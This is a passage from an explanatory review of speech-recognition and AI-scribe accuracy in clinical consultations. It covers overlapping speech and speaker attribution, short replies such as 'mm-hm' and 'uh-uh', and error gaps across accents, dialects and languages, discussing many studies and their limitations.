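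Developers can reduce the problem within Whisper. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a few of the model's components cut invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80%. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran, which cut their rate of invented text for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

Such remedies can also make the model miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had added noise and other non-speech audio to its training. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, against 69.8% for large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips that contained a repeated word or phrase, so it might omit a patient's answer of "no, no, no". Zolkepli's own fix trains the model on both silence that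 it should leave blank and recordings in which somebody does say "thank you for watching". The best version wrote words on 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

Many products take the simpler approach of putting a voice activity detector in front of the recogniser. This small model decides which stretches of audio contain speech, and the software discards the rest. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper with a common detector, Silero, Whisper wrote no text on the ten clips without speech, but Silero also discarded quiet speech. On studio recordings of 107 people whispering a well-known passage, Whisper's WER was 11.5% when it received all the audio and 38.3% when Silero filtered it first. In a smaller test with one speaker, making Silero more sensitive barely helped. With a different detector,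 TEN, the WER on the 107 recordings was 14.4%, but Whisper wrote text on two of the ten clips without speech.

Hosted services differ in the same way, and customers can't see why. On the same whispered passage, Mansoor and colleagues measured a WER of 1.1% for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, 2.1% for GPT-Live-Transcribe and 25.0% for Zoom Scribe. When the same people spoke normally, all three were at 1.3% or below. Nearly all of Zoom's errors were missing words. The readers were volunteers in a soundproofed studio, but patients also speak faintly when they are breathless, in pain or embarrassed. Missing words leave no visible gap in the finished text, so a clinician may not notice them unless the software warns that the audio was poor.

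## Overlapping talk, short replies and words given to the wrong person

Software can safely leave out a television in the background, but when a patient starts answering before the clinician has finished the question, it has to transcribe both speakers from the same audio and attribute the words to the right person.

### What happens when two people speak at once

Suppose a clinician asks, "Are you allergic to penicillin or any other antibiotics?" and the patient says "yes" straight after "penicillin". For about a third of a second, the microphone records the sum of two signals:

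$$x(t) = s_{\text{clinician}}(t) + s_{\text{patient}}(t)$$

Many different pairs of voices could add up to the same $x(t)$, so $x(t)$ alone does not determine the two voices. If the two people are equally loud at the microphone, the patient's answer has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, and the competing sound is another clear voice.

An ordinary recogniser writes a single stream of words. If the patient says "yes" just as the clinician says the "or" in "penicillin or any other antibiotics", the recogniser may follow the louder voice and drop the "yes". It may instead write "penicillin yes or any other antibiotics", or blend the two sounds into a word nobody said. Its learned word patterns favour dropping the "yes", because "penicillin or any other" is a far more likely phrase than "penicillin yes or".

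Diarization can add errors to those from speech recognition. A simple diarizer allows only one speaker at any moment, so a "yes" spoken over the clinician can be recognized correctly but attributed to the clinician. Matching words to speakers also requires the time of each word, which is unreliable during overlap. Zamyrova and van den Heuvel (2026), in *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization*, found that Whisper timed the words in short overlaps one after another, as if the speakers had taken turns. In long overlaps, it gave every word the same time.

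Overlapping talk takes up little of most visits, but it tends to occur where answers begin. It made up 4.35% of the audio in the rural Indian consultations that *DASHA* (2026) used. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) reviewed 35 real calls in which an automated voice agent followed up patients after cataract surgery. Twenty of the calls had overlap in a part that mattered for safety, and 22 of the 27 overlaps came while the agent was taking the history. Seven were what conversation analysts call recognitional, meaning that the listener could tell how a sentence would end and responded early. People may interrupt software more freely than they interrupt a clinician, so the calls are better evidence of where overlap occurs than of how often it occurs.

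### Separating the speakers

One remedy is to diarize first and then transcribe. Modern diarizers can mark two people as speaking at the same moment, and the recogniser uses those marks to transcribe one person at a time. DiCoW, a variant of Whisper, works this way. However, the diarizer's mistakes carry through to the recogniser. If the diarizer misses a half-second "no", no mark directs the recogniser to it. If the diarizer counts one person as two, the transcript can contain redundant words.

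Another approach separates the voices before recognition. A model estimates what each person would have sounded like alone, and an ordinary recogniser transcribes each estimate. Several microphones make this easier, because each voice reaches them at slightly different times and strengths. Separation fails when part of one voice remains in the other's audio, or when the software matches a separated voice to the wrong person.

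*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) found that in 20 real office meetings, transcribing overlapping talk, even with errors, gave a lower error rate than leaving it out. Leaving out the overlapping stretches gave a cpWER of 55.4%, transcribing the mixed audio without separation gave 42.5%, and separating the voices and matching them to speakers again gave 34.4%.

Using the mixed audio to learn what each person sounds like also put two people's voices in one profile, which made it less reliable for identifying either of them. This barely changed cpWER, which does not depend on the names on the labels. But when the researchers scored the words by the identity that the system had assigned to each voice, the error rate rose from 41.4% to 67.8%.

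The remaining option is to train one model to transcribe several speakers. Its training transcripts put everyone's words in one stream, with a label wherever the speaker changes. This avoids passing errors from one model to the next, but it requires overlapping speech with exact transcripts, which is expensive to produce. Researchers can create artificial overlap by mixing recordings, as *Modeling Overlapped Speech with Shuffles* (2026) did with audiobook sentences. The mixed recordings lack much of what happens in a consultation, because people reading separately do not answer each other or time an "mm-hm" to the other's pause.

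Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke What When?*, compared these designs on real interviews, meetings and dinner parties, none of them clinical. They calculated tcpWER separately for overlapping and single-speaker speech:

$$\text{tcpWER}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{E_{\text{overlap}}}{N_{\text{overlap}}} \qquad \text{tcpWER}_{\text{single}} = \frac{E_{\text{single}}}{N_{\text{single}}}$$

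Here $E$ is the number of word errors in that kind of speech, including words attributed to the wrong speaker, and $N$ is the number of words spoken in it. Each cell below gives the rate for overlapping speech, then the rate for single-speaker speech.

| System | Interviews, 2 people | Meetings, 3–7 people | Dinner parties, 4 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCoW: diarizes first, one microphone | 16.0% / 13.3% | 29.0% / 7.8% | 37.7% / 34.6% |
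| VibeVoice: single model, one microphone | 20.1% / 12.0% | 44.3% / 13.5% | 78.4% / 51.5% |
| NTT: separates voices, several microphones | 14.2% / 16.6% | 17.9% / 6.4% | 26.3% / 21.9% |

In the meetings, all three systems made roughly three to four times as many errors per word in overlapping speech as in speech without overlap. Tawara and colleagues report that overlapping speech accounted for about 90% of the errors, partly because it contained about three-quarters of the words.

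The gap was much smaller in the two-person interviews. The NTT system even did slightly worse on single-speaker speech, which the researchers attributed to it miscounting the speakers. A visit with one patient most resembles these interviews, but a visit where a parent, partner or nurse is also in the room is closer to a meeting.

VibeVoice's errors are especially relevant to clinical use. When people overlapped, it often transcribed only the dominant speaker, particularly when the other person's short reply came entirely while the dominant speaker was talking. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, did even worse, with a cpWER of 58.3% on the two-person interviews, compared with 14.5% for DiCoW.

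Extra microphones reduced errors even without voice separation. When the researchers transcribed each microphone's recording of the interviews separately and combined the transcripts, tcpWER fell from 14.7% to 10.1% for DiCoW and from 16.3% to 10.8% for VibeVoice.

### When a third person joins

Zamyrova and van den Heuvel are developing a single-model system for Dutch medical visits. They fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 to write speaker labels into its transcript and tested it on everyday face-to-face conversations. The mean cpWER rose from 55% with two speakers to 84.4% with three, and the mean DER rose from 46% to 60.9%.

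The third speaker only partly explains the errors. The training set also had fewer of the harder three-speaker recordings, with 106 compared to 503 with two speakers. Some errors were unrelated to speakers and occurred because the reference transcripts kept spoken forms of words that Whisper wrote in standard spelling.

The model's method of tracking speakers is a more general weakness. It processes audio in chunks of up to 30 seconds and assigns speaker labels based on its own recent transcript, which has a length limit. The third speakers contributed only about a fifth of the talk, so their lines could drop out of the transcript before they spoke again. A wrong label also stays in the transcript and leads to later errors. The median DER doubled after the first 30 seconds. A daughter who speaks twice during her father's appointment would be difficult for this design to track, though the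 error rate in a real visit could be very different.

### Clinical conversation has shorter turns

Diarization can be inaccurate in a consultation even when speakers rarely overlap. In *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization on African-Accented English*, Okocha, Ezema and Grant (2025) tested four commercial and four open diarization systems on 20 role-played consultations and 29 general conversations. The average diarization error rate was 33.4% for the consultations and 15.2% for the general conversations, and all eight systems did worse on the consultations. AssemblyAI had the lowest error rate on the consultations, 25.7%, and Soniox had the highest, 42.2%.

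The researchers split the errors into their parts, averaged over the systems and given as a percentage of speech time:

| Conversation | False speech | Missed speech | Wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 18.0% | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| General | 7.0% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 11.0 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

(The parts add up to slightly more than the averages above, because the paper's tables do not quite agree.)

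Okocha and colleagues attribute the gap to short turns and frequent overlap, but their measurements support only short turns as an explanation. They report that overlap made up 0.14% of the clinical conversations and 0.10% of the general ones. Turns lasted an average of 3.3 seconds in the consultations and 30.7 seconds elsewhere.

Short turns raise DER because the system can misplace the start and end of each turn, and this test allowed no margin for error. If a system marks every turn as starting a quarter of a second early and ending a quarter of a second late, the extra half-second is 15% of a 3.3-second turn but less than 2% of a 30.7-second one. Mistakes of that size could account for the whole rise in false speech, even if no one interrupted.

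More than half of the 33% DER was false speech, so the figure does not mean that a third of the patient's words were attributed to the clinician. Including a little silence around a sentence may do no harm to a medical record. Missed speech is more worrying, because nine missed seconds in every hundred could contain many one-word answers.

The study had no matching consultations in other accents, so it cannot show how much the accents contributed. It reports that fine-tuning one open system, Pyannote, on 67.7 hours of African-accented speech cut its DER from 31.46% to 15.73% on consultations and from 19.03% to 9.52% on general conversation. After rounding, both new figures are exactly half the old ones, which is rare in real measurements, so the size of the improvement needs confirmation.

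### "Mm-hm", "uh-uh", "yes" and "no"

A patient can answer "Are you allergic to aspirin?" with a sound that lasts a fraction of a second. *"Mm-hm," "Uh-uh"* (Tran, Latif and colleagues, 2023) measured how speech recognisers handle such answers. Two research assistants in a sound studio read aloud transcripts of 36 real primary care visits from 2007 to 2009. In November 2021 the researchers ran the recordings through Google's and Amazon's recognisers for clinical conversation.

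Sounds such as "mm-hm", "um" and "uh-uh" made up 3,284 of the 135,647 words. Most were hesitations or signs that somebody was listening. Only 76 carried clinical information, and patients spoke 75 of those.

| Words counted | Google WER | Amazon WER |
|---|---|---|
| All spoken words | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Frequent sounds such as "mm-hm" and "um" | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| The 76 sounds that carried clinical information | 94.7% | 98.7% |

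Google mostly replaced the 76 sounds with something else, while Amazon left out nearly two-thirds of them. When a clinician asked, "And your dad had lung cancer?", the transcript omitted the patient's "mm-hm". In other examples, one patient's "mm", meaning yes, and another's "uh-uh", meaning no, were both transcribed as "hum-um".

Google's 94.7% error rate probably overstates the loss of meaning. Across all the recordings, when Google replaced "mm-hm", it usually wrote "um-hum", which many readers would take as a yes. Tran and colleagues counted the meaning as lost in all 72 of Google's errors, although they found no case in which a yes had turned into a no. It is harder to dispute that Amazon's deletions lost meaning. In their review, Atiku and colleagues repeat the finding as misrecognition "in over 90% of cases", but don't say that this applies only to the 76 clinically relevant sounds.

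These recordings had almost ideal sound, so noise cannot explain the result. Short replies give the recogniser little acoustic evidence, and "uh-huh" and "uh-uh" sound alike despite having opposite meanings. Learned word patterns don't help much either, because both yes and no are plausible after "Are you allergic to aspirin?" The words "yes" and "no" are more distinct than a hum, but just as brief and as easy to talk over.

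Training also biases recognisers towards clean text, as *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) explains. In that paper's recordings, only 7% of Whisper's transcripts contained any filler word. Apartsin, Goren and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Words* that recognisers typically dismiss "mmm" and "hmm" as non-words. Removing such sounds usually makes a transcript easier to read, but in Tran's visits it would have deleted the patient's answer in about 2% of cases.

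A clinician's "mm-hm" during a patient's story usually means "go on", but a patient's "mm-hm" after a question means "yes". If the system attributes the patient's reply to the clinician, the transcript can lose the answer.

Newer tests show that recognisers can learn to keep these sounds. In Zamyrova and van den Heuvel's study, fine-tuning raised the share of common Dutch fillers that Whisper transcribed correctly from 7% to 63%. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) found that CrisperWhisper got 93% of "uh" and "um" right. But those sounds are hesitations, and a system that keeps them may still confuse "uh-huh" with "uh-uh".

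Survey interviews come closer to a clinician's questions. *InterView-C* (October 2026) tested current open recognisers on interviews in which people often answered with one word. WhisperX had a WER of 8.0% and Qwen3-ASR 10.4%. But each person wore a headset and the interviewers mostly read from a script, so the overall WER could be low even if answers were lost. Tran and colleagues counted clinical answers, but their figures are now five years old, and none of these newer tests does the same.

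Clinicians can work around the problem by confirming the answer aloud, as Tran and colleagues recommend. Saying "So you're not allergic to aspirin", for example, gives the recogniser a full sentence to transcribe and lets the patient correct a misunderstanding.

### Other people's illnesses in the patient's note

Commercial AI scribes vary in how they handle a third voice. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six products on recordings of four simulated primary care visits with added noises, interruptions and extra speakers. The paper numbers the products instead of naming them.

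All six scribes left out sounds such as typing and shuffled paper, but speech from outside the consultation was harder to exclude. Scribe 1 kept an interruption out of both the transcript and the note. Four others included fragments of it in the transcript but not in the note. Scribe 6, which had the most subscribers of the six (about 21,000), included information from the interruption in the note.

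Scribes 2 and 5 often failed to distinguish more than two speakers, and their notes attributed a third person's statements to the patient. Scribe 2 had earned the top rating for both its transcripts and its notes, so a good overall rating did not guarantee correct attribution when a companion was in the room. The test used only four visits and a three-point scale, and the products may have changed since it was published in July 2025.

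Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters*, found no drop in average note scores when a third person spoke. In December 2024 they tested three AI scribes on visits that hospital staff had acted from scripts. Clinicians scored the notes from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.98 for ordinary visits, 4.09 when a companion took part and 4.14 when a nurse interrupted.

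This is evidence that an extra person doesn't necessarily ruin a note. But the staff spoke in a soundproof room with little overlap, and the interrupted visits were shorter, so the scribe had less to record. The scores also average completeness, correctness and conciseness over every section of the note, so a relative's diagnosis mistakenly recorded in the patient's history would barely change them.

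Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, in January and February 2026 for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. All of them used the ambient scribe Abridge in routine outpatient care. Ten described drafts that attributed words to the wrong person or included information that was not about the patient.

In one case, the draft recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's own. In another, a nurse came into the room to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy orders, and the discussion ended up in the draft. One clinician complained that the scribe presented the clinician's diagnosis "as if the patient said it". The clinicians noticed and corrected these errors, but interviews cannot reveal errors that nobody noticed. The figure of ten people out of 30 also does not measure how often errors occur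 per visit.

Some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with diarization. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family physicians around Toronto in autumn 2024. Together, the physicians used six different scribes, and they often had to clarify in their notes who had said what. But in one physician's example, the patient himself mentioned that his wife's leg also hurt, and the scribe added her leg pain to his note.

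That error could have occurred even with a correct speaker label, because the husband did say the words. Separate microphones would not have helped. The note-writing model had to infer from "her leg" that the pain was somebody else's. Guo and colleagues do not report whether the patient or the spouse mentioned the transplant, so better diarization might or might not have prevented the transplant error.

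## Accents, dialects and differences between speakers

Speech software can work well for a clinician and badly for the patient, even when they take turns and each has a good microphone. The patient may pronounce words differently, use different grammar, or have an illness that affects speech. Concern about unequal accuracy goes back to *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), in which Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers on non-medical interviews with Black and White Americans. The error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers. According to Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, the gap in the 2020 study was just as large when both groups said the same phrases. Koenecke and colleagues therefore attributed it mainly to how the systems modelled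 sound.

### How accents and dialects cause errors

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. It affects individual sounds, and also the rhythm and stress that help a listener hear where one word ends and the next begins. A dialect has its own grammar and vocabulary as well.

Many English speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes'". This is common in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent rules, but other varieties of English have it too. The shortened word sounds similar to more words than the full one does. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, "tes" is one sound away from 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten". In a medical history, dropping the consonant can change the meaning, since "I stopped smoking" and "I stop smoking" differ by a single "t". In accents that drop the "r" at the end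 of a syllable, as most accents in England do, "hypertension" and "hypotension" may differ by only one weak vowel.

English speakers usually lengthen stressed syllables and shorten the rest, and a recogniser trained on their speech learns that rhythm. People whose first language gives syllables more equal weight may pronounce small words such as "of" in full, or stress a different part of a long word. The recogniser may then put a word boundary in the wrong place. In *Performant ASR Models for Medical Entities in Accented Speech*, Afonja, Olatunji and colleagues (2024) give the example of "spironolactone", a heart drug, which was transcribed as "spiro no lactone".

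A dialect's grammar can cause more recognition errors than its pronunciation. African American English allows a speaker to leave out "is" or "are" in the present tense, as in "She happy". Mojarad and Tang tested five speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances from non-medical interviews with 223 Black Americans. A missing "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than a dropped consonant, which mainly affected the word it belonged to. When an utterance had both features, their effects added up, with no sign that one made the other worse.

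Speech recognition software can get dialect grammar wrong partly because it learned word patterns mostly from speech and text in which a verb follows "he". If a patient's wife says "He tired all the time", the software may write "He tried all the time", which has the expected verb and nearly the same sounds. Some dialect grammar also conveys medical information. "I be dizzy" means that the speaker is regularly dizzy, so a transcript that changes it to "I'm dizzy" no longer shows that the symptom recurs.

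Thin training data turns such differences into errors. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all its recordings:

$$\bar{L} = \sum_g p_g L_g$$

Here $L_g$ is the error on speech from group $g$, and $p_g$ is that group's share of the data. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of the recordings. Halving its error rate from 40% to 20% lowers the average by 0.2 percentage points, about as much as lowering everyone else's error rate from 10% to 9.8%. Training therefore does little to make the model learn the rarer pattern. Real shares can be far smaller. Mojarad and Tang cite estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open text collections for training language models. Common quality filters also remove African American English more often than mainstream American English.

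Larger models have not reliably solved the problem. In Mojarad and Tang's tests, larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with a dropped consonant or a missing "is" did not consistently decrease. They also cite a 2026 evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, which found that the performance gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably narrowing. Balanced training data may not be enough either, since a recogniser trained on a balanced mix of Irish dialects still handled some of them better than others.

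A single pronunciation feature may have only a small effect. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, dropped consonants and "-in'" for "-ing" raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate by two to four percentage points on interviews from 1968 and 1969. Adding a language model cut sound-alike mistakes from 1,006 to 277. But the researchers trained that language model on transcripts of the same interviews, so it would probably help less with new speakers.

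### Black and White patients in home care

In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested recognisers on real home visits in New York City. Nurses and patients wore wireless microphones on their clothing. The paper describes 35 Black and White patients, but the accuracy test used only ten recordings, five from each group. The researchers chose long recordings with talkative patients and little background noise. They transcribed the patients' 860 utterances by hand, 475 from the Black patients and 385 from the White patients, and compared these transcripts with the output of four systems.

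The table gives the median WER. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were really alike.

| System | White patients | Black patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe, general version | 33% | 50% | 0.016 |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 37% | 54% | 0.0012 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 72% | 75% | 0.66 |

The fourth system, Wav2Vec2, had a median WER of 91%, and the researchers dropped it before comparing the groups. Whisper got nearly three-quarters of the words wrong across the groups, which left little room for a larger gap between them, so its small gap is not reassuring.

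The audio was clear enough for outside transcription services to achieve a WER of 14%, though the researchers rejected them as too inaccurate for the reference transcripts. Part of the software's much higher rate came from diarization, which the researchers used to pick out the patient's words. If the software recognised a patient's word correctly but labelled it as the nurse's, it counted as an error. Error rates were highest for short utterances. Amazon's general system averaged a WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven.

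Short answers don't readily explain the gap between the groups, though, because Black patients in the paper averaged 12.8 words per utterance and White patients 12.6.

The small number of patients is a bigger problem. The p-values appear to treat utterances as independent, but all the utterances from one patient share the same voice, microphone placement and state of health. One or two people who were hard to transcribe could account for much of the 17-point gap between the two groups of five. The study also grouped patients by race and did not measure how many features of African American English each patient used. The gap is in the same direction as in Koenecke's much larger study, but its size in home care remains uncertain.

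The gap also varied with the kind of word. Amazon's general system dropped negations mainly from Black patients' speech, which could reverse the meaning of a statement about a symptom. But Amazon's general and medical systems both had higher error rates on medical names spoken by White patients. That result could easily be chance, because the recordings contained only 21 medical names, including "Tylenol" and "Xanax". The medical system missed 10 of them and the general system missed 13, although the medical system was less accurate overall. Zolnoori and colleagues suggest that the medical system was trained on clinicians' language, while the general system was better prepared for how patients talk.

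### Psychiatric interviews in India

A larger test on real clinical speech comes from the National Institute of Mental Health and Neuro Sciences (NIMHANS) in Bangalore. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (December 2025), Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues ran eight systems on 162 interviews between patients and clinicians, which staff had recorded on Android phones in busy wards and outpatient rooms. The test covers Indian English, Hindi and Kannada, a language of southern India.

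| System | English WER | Hindi WER | Kannada WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.15% | 18.52% | 35.01% |
| Sarvam Saarika 2.5 | 34.33% | 39.03% | 54.37% |
| Gemma 3n | 40.22% | 48.14% | 90.90% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 46.76% | 71.68% | 98.55% |
| Omnilingual ASR | 58.64% | 44.42% | 77.21% |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 74.60% | 85.55% | 94.90% |
| Vaani Whisper | not tested | 43.55% | 75.35% |
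| IndicWhisper | not tested | 70.30% | 97.05% |

The choice of system mattered at least as much as the language. Gemini made fewer errors per word in Kannada than Whisper did in English. Whisper and Google's service failed in Kannada mostly by leaving words out, and Google's service left out 84% of the words in the median interview. Even among systems adapted to Indian languages, the word error rate in Kannada ranged from 54% for Sarvam to 97% for IndicWhisper.

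The columns are not directly comparable. Kannada can express in one long word what English may express in several, so one wrong sound can affect a larger share of a sentence. The interviews in each language also involved different patients. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, the order of the languages fits the amount of training data available. Clinicians in a pilot described in *The MediVoice implementation journey* similarly noticed that their scribe worked well in English, Mandarin and Malay, but worse in Hokkien and Cantonese.

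Kumar and colleagues also report that Sarvam did worse with less educated patients. WER was 43.15% for patients without a degree and 37.57% for graduates, a gap of 5.6 points. They suggest that less educated people use dialects and colloquialisms that are rare in training data. But 60% of the graduates' interviews were in English, the easiest language for Sarvam, compared with 18% of the others. The gap looks different within each language:

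| Language | No degree (interviews) | Graduates (interviews) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31.90% (18) | 32.77% (36) | −0.87 |
| Hindi | 39.40% (44) | 37.06% (14) | 2.34 |
| Kannada | 54.27% (40) | 48.86% (10) | 5.41 |

In English the gap reverses. Weighting each language's gap by its share of the 162 interviews shows roughly what would remain if both groups had the same mix of languages:

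$$\frac{54 \times (-0.87) + 58 \times 2.34 + 50 \times 5.41}{162} \approx 2.2$$

So the mix of languages accounts for more than half of the overall gap. Most of the rest comes from Kannada, which had only ten interviews with graduates. Education might still matter for Kannada speakers, but the audit is weak evidence that it matters in general.

The regional results also need cautious interpretation. Sarvam's word error rate for English-speaking patients from western India was 60.76%, and Kumar and colleagues infer that people from the region often use abbreviations, but the figure comes from a single interview.

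### Why patients are harder to transcribe than clinicians

The NIMHANS audit also found that Sarvam transcribed clinicians more accurately than patients. The median WER was 56.75% for patients and 50.45% for clinicians. The patients' rate was higher in all three languages, by 2.8 points in English, 9.6 in Kannada and 10.8 in Hindi.

Only seven clinicians took part, and WER was 48.42% for the women and 65.60% for the men, a much larger gap than the one between clinicians and patients. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Male patients had a WER of 63.19% and female patients 62.60%, so the figure for all patients should lie between those two, but it is reported as 56.75%. In English, patients (47.22%) and clinicians (44.44%) both had higher WERs than the interviews as a whole (34.33%). Errors in assigning words to speakers may explain the English figures, because a word assigned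 to the wrong person counts as an error for both. For these reasons, the direction of the gap between clinicians and patients is more credible than its size.

Other studies have found differences in the same direction. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) used Google's NotebookLM to transcribe twelve staged visits between medical students and three actors playing the patient. They did this in May and June 2025, when NotebookLM ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It replaced or left out 7.2% of the actors' words and 1.9% of the students' words. It made ten errors per visit that changed the meaning of the actors' speech and nine that changed the meaning of the students' speech. But the actors spoke only a third as many words, so they had over three times as many of these errors per word.

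Most errors in the actors' speech were words missing from the transcript, and the flow of conversation seems to have affected the error rate. The actor with the lowest error rate, 4.2%, was in visits that averaged five overlaps. The other two had error rates of 7.6% and 8.7%, and their visits had 20 or more. When other people re-enacted six of the visits close to a microphone and without overlap, errors across both speakers fell from 3.2% to 1.0% of words. The voices, sound quality and turn-taking all changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change helped.

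*TriageSim* (2026) used only software to generate 814 conversations between emergency nurses and patients with Australian, Chinese, Indian or Middle Eastern accents. The speech recogniser's error rate was 5.7% for nurses and 16.0% for patients. The developers had deliberately given the patients more hesitation and more varied accents, so the test shows that these features can produce a large gap in error rates, but it doesn't measure the gap in a real emergency department.

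Kumar and colleagues also note that clinicians ask complete questions in predictable medical phrases that fit the word patterns a recogniser has learned. Patients give short answers, break off sentences, use local words and move between languages. They may also be further from the microphone. An average WER for the whole visit hides the patients' higher error rate, because the clinician often does most of the talking. In Nolan and Burke's visits, the average was 3.3%, less than half the rate for the patients.

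### African accents and medical terms

Medical vocabulary adds to the difficulty of an unfamiliar accent. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) presents 20 role-played consultations and 29 general conversations, recorded in English by speakers from Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Okocha and colleagues appear to have used the same recordings to test diarization. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 23.8% on the consultations and 19.2% on the general conversations, compared with 27.4% and 21.3% for NVIDIA's Canary and 88.4% and 81.2% for Wav2Vec2.

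Sanni and colleagues conclude that African accents raise WER by 5 to 20 points, based on published results for other collections. The estimate depends heavily on which collection is used for comparison. Whisper's WER was 11.3% on one set of company earnings calls but 16.0% on a set of meetings, and the latter is only about three points below its WER on African-accented general conversation. No group with another accent acted out the same consultations, so the test can't separate the effect of accent from those of topic, recording quality and conversational style. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) adds about 25 longer doctor–patient conversations from Nigeria, but these are also simulated.

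Afonja and colleagues looked more closely at medical terms. They tested 19 systems on 2,844 clips of clinical text read aloud in 93 African accents, then fine-tuned Whisper-medium on similar recordings. The table shows some of the results. A medication term counted as recovered only if the spelling was exact.

| System | WER | Medical WER | Medication terms recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 37.3% | 45.4% | 42.5% |
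| Microsoft Azure | 44.2% | 49.1% | 61.1% |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 51.6% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Google, medical version | 52.7% | 43.4% | 56.8% |
| Whisper-medium, as released | 39.2% | 48.7% | 34.3% |
| Whisper-medium, fine-tuned on general accented speech | 53.2% | 71.1% | 11.4% |
| Whisper-medium, fine-tuned on clinical accented speech | 26.4% | 38.8% | 65.9% |
| Whisper-medium, fine-tuned on both | 24.1% | 36.5% | 73.1% |

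Whisper-large had the lowest WER of any system before fine-tuning, but Azure recovered far more medication terms. A hospital choosing by overall WER would therefore have picked a system that missed more of those terms.

Fine-tuning Whisper-medium on accented speech about general topics made it much worse on clinical speech, and the share of medication terms it recovered fell by two-thirds. Fine-tuning it on accented clinical speech instead nearly doubled the share it recovered. The model needed training examples of medical words spoken in the accent, not just examples of the accent. Even the best version missed more than a quarter of the medication terms.

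Some of those misses were harmless misspellings, such as "quinidan" for "quinidine". Others lost the meaning, as when a clip described a patient's lungs as "clear but dim" and Amazon's medical system wrote "last clear but deems". The reference texts also contained abbreviations such as "Pt" for "patient", which probably inflated the error rates. As with the role-played consultations, no comparison group with other accents read the same text.

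Language models can use context to correct some transcription errors caused by accents. Fatapour and colleagues report in *Accents Still Confuse AI* that GPT-4o restored the accuracy Whisper had lost on non-native clinical speech. However, Alabbad and Alhoshan cite another study in which such correction did not consistently close the gap between regions.

### A scribe test that found no accent effect

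Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, seem to contradict all this. Between January and September 2025 they tested one AI scribe on simulated primary care visits in Bristol, England. They re-voiced verified transcripts of five acted consultations in different accents, including American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish, using mostly synthetic voices. Sometimes the patient had the accent and sometimes the doctor. They then counted omissions, inaccuracies and invented statements in the scribe's notes. They detected no significant effect of the patient's accent (p = 0.851) or the doctor's (p = 0.98) on the total number of errors.

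The accent test could easily have missed a moderate effect, so its high p-value does not show that accents have no effect. The test had 70 consultations, which left about five for each accent in each role. With two groups of five notes, a standard rank test detects a difference only if the notes in one group have more errors in at least 23 of the 25 possible pairings. Notes from Chinese-accented and Indian-accented doctors had slightly more omissions, but chance could have produced the differences.

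The staged audio also removed much of what makes accented speech difficult. Every voice read the same words, so the test changed pronunciation without changing grammar or vocabulary. The researchers chose synthetic voices that were easy to understand, and synthetic speakers don't mumble, hurry or talk over each other. Draper and colleagues also included some human speakers with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents, and the notes had similar numbers of errors. This supports using good synthetic voices to test accents, though again there were few recordings.

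The gap between speakers also depends on the system. Zolnoori and colleagues found a 17-point gap with Amazon's recognisers and almost none with Whisper, and a newer scribe might do better than any of them. But one product's results can't be assumed to apply to others, since BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) describes a "great disparity" between scribes on the market. Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH) in London says that its scribe, Tortus, transcribed a wide variety of accents well. But most of Tortus's transcripts in O'Kane's single-speaker test had a clinically significant error, so similar performance across accents doesn't necessarily mean that the transcripts are safe.

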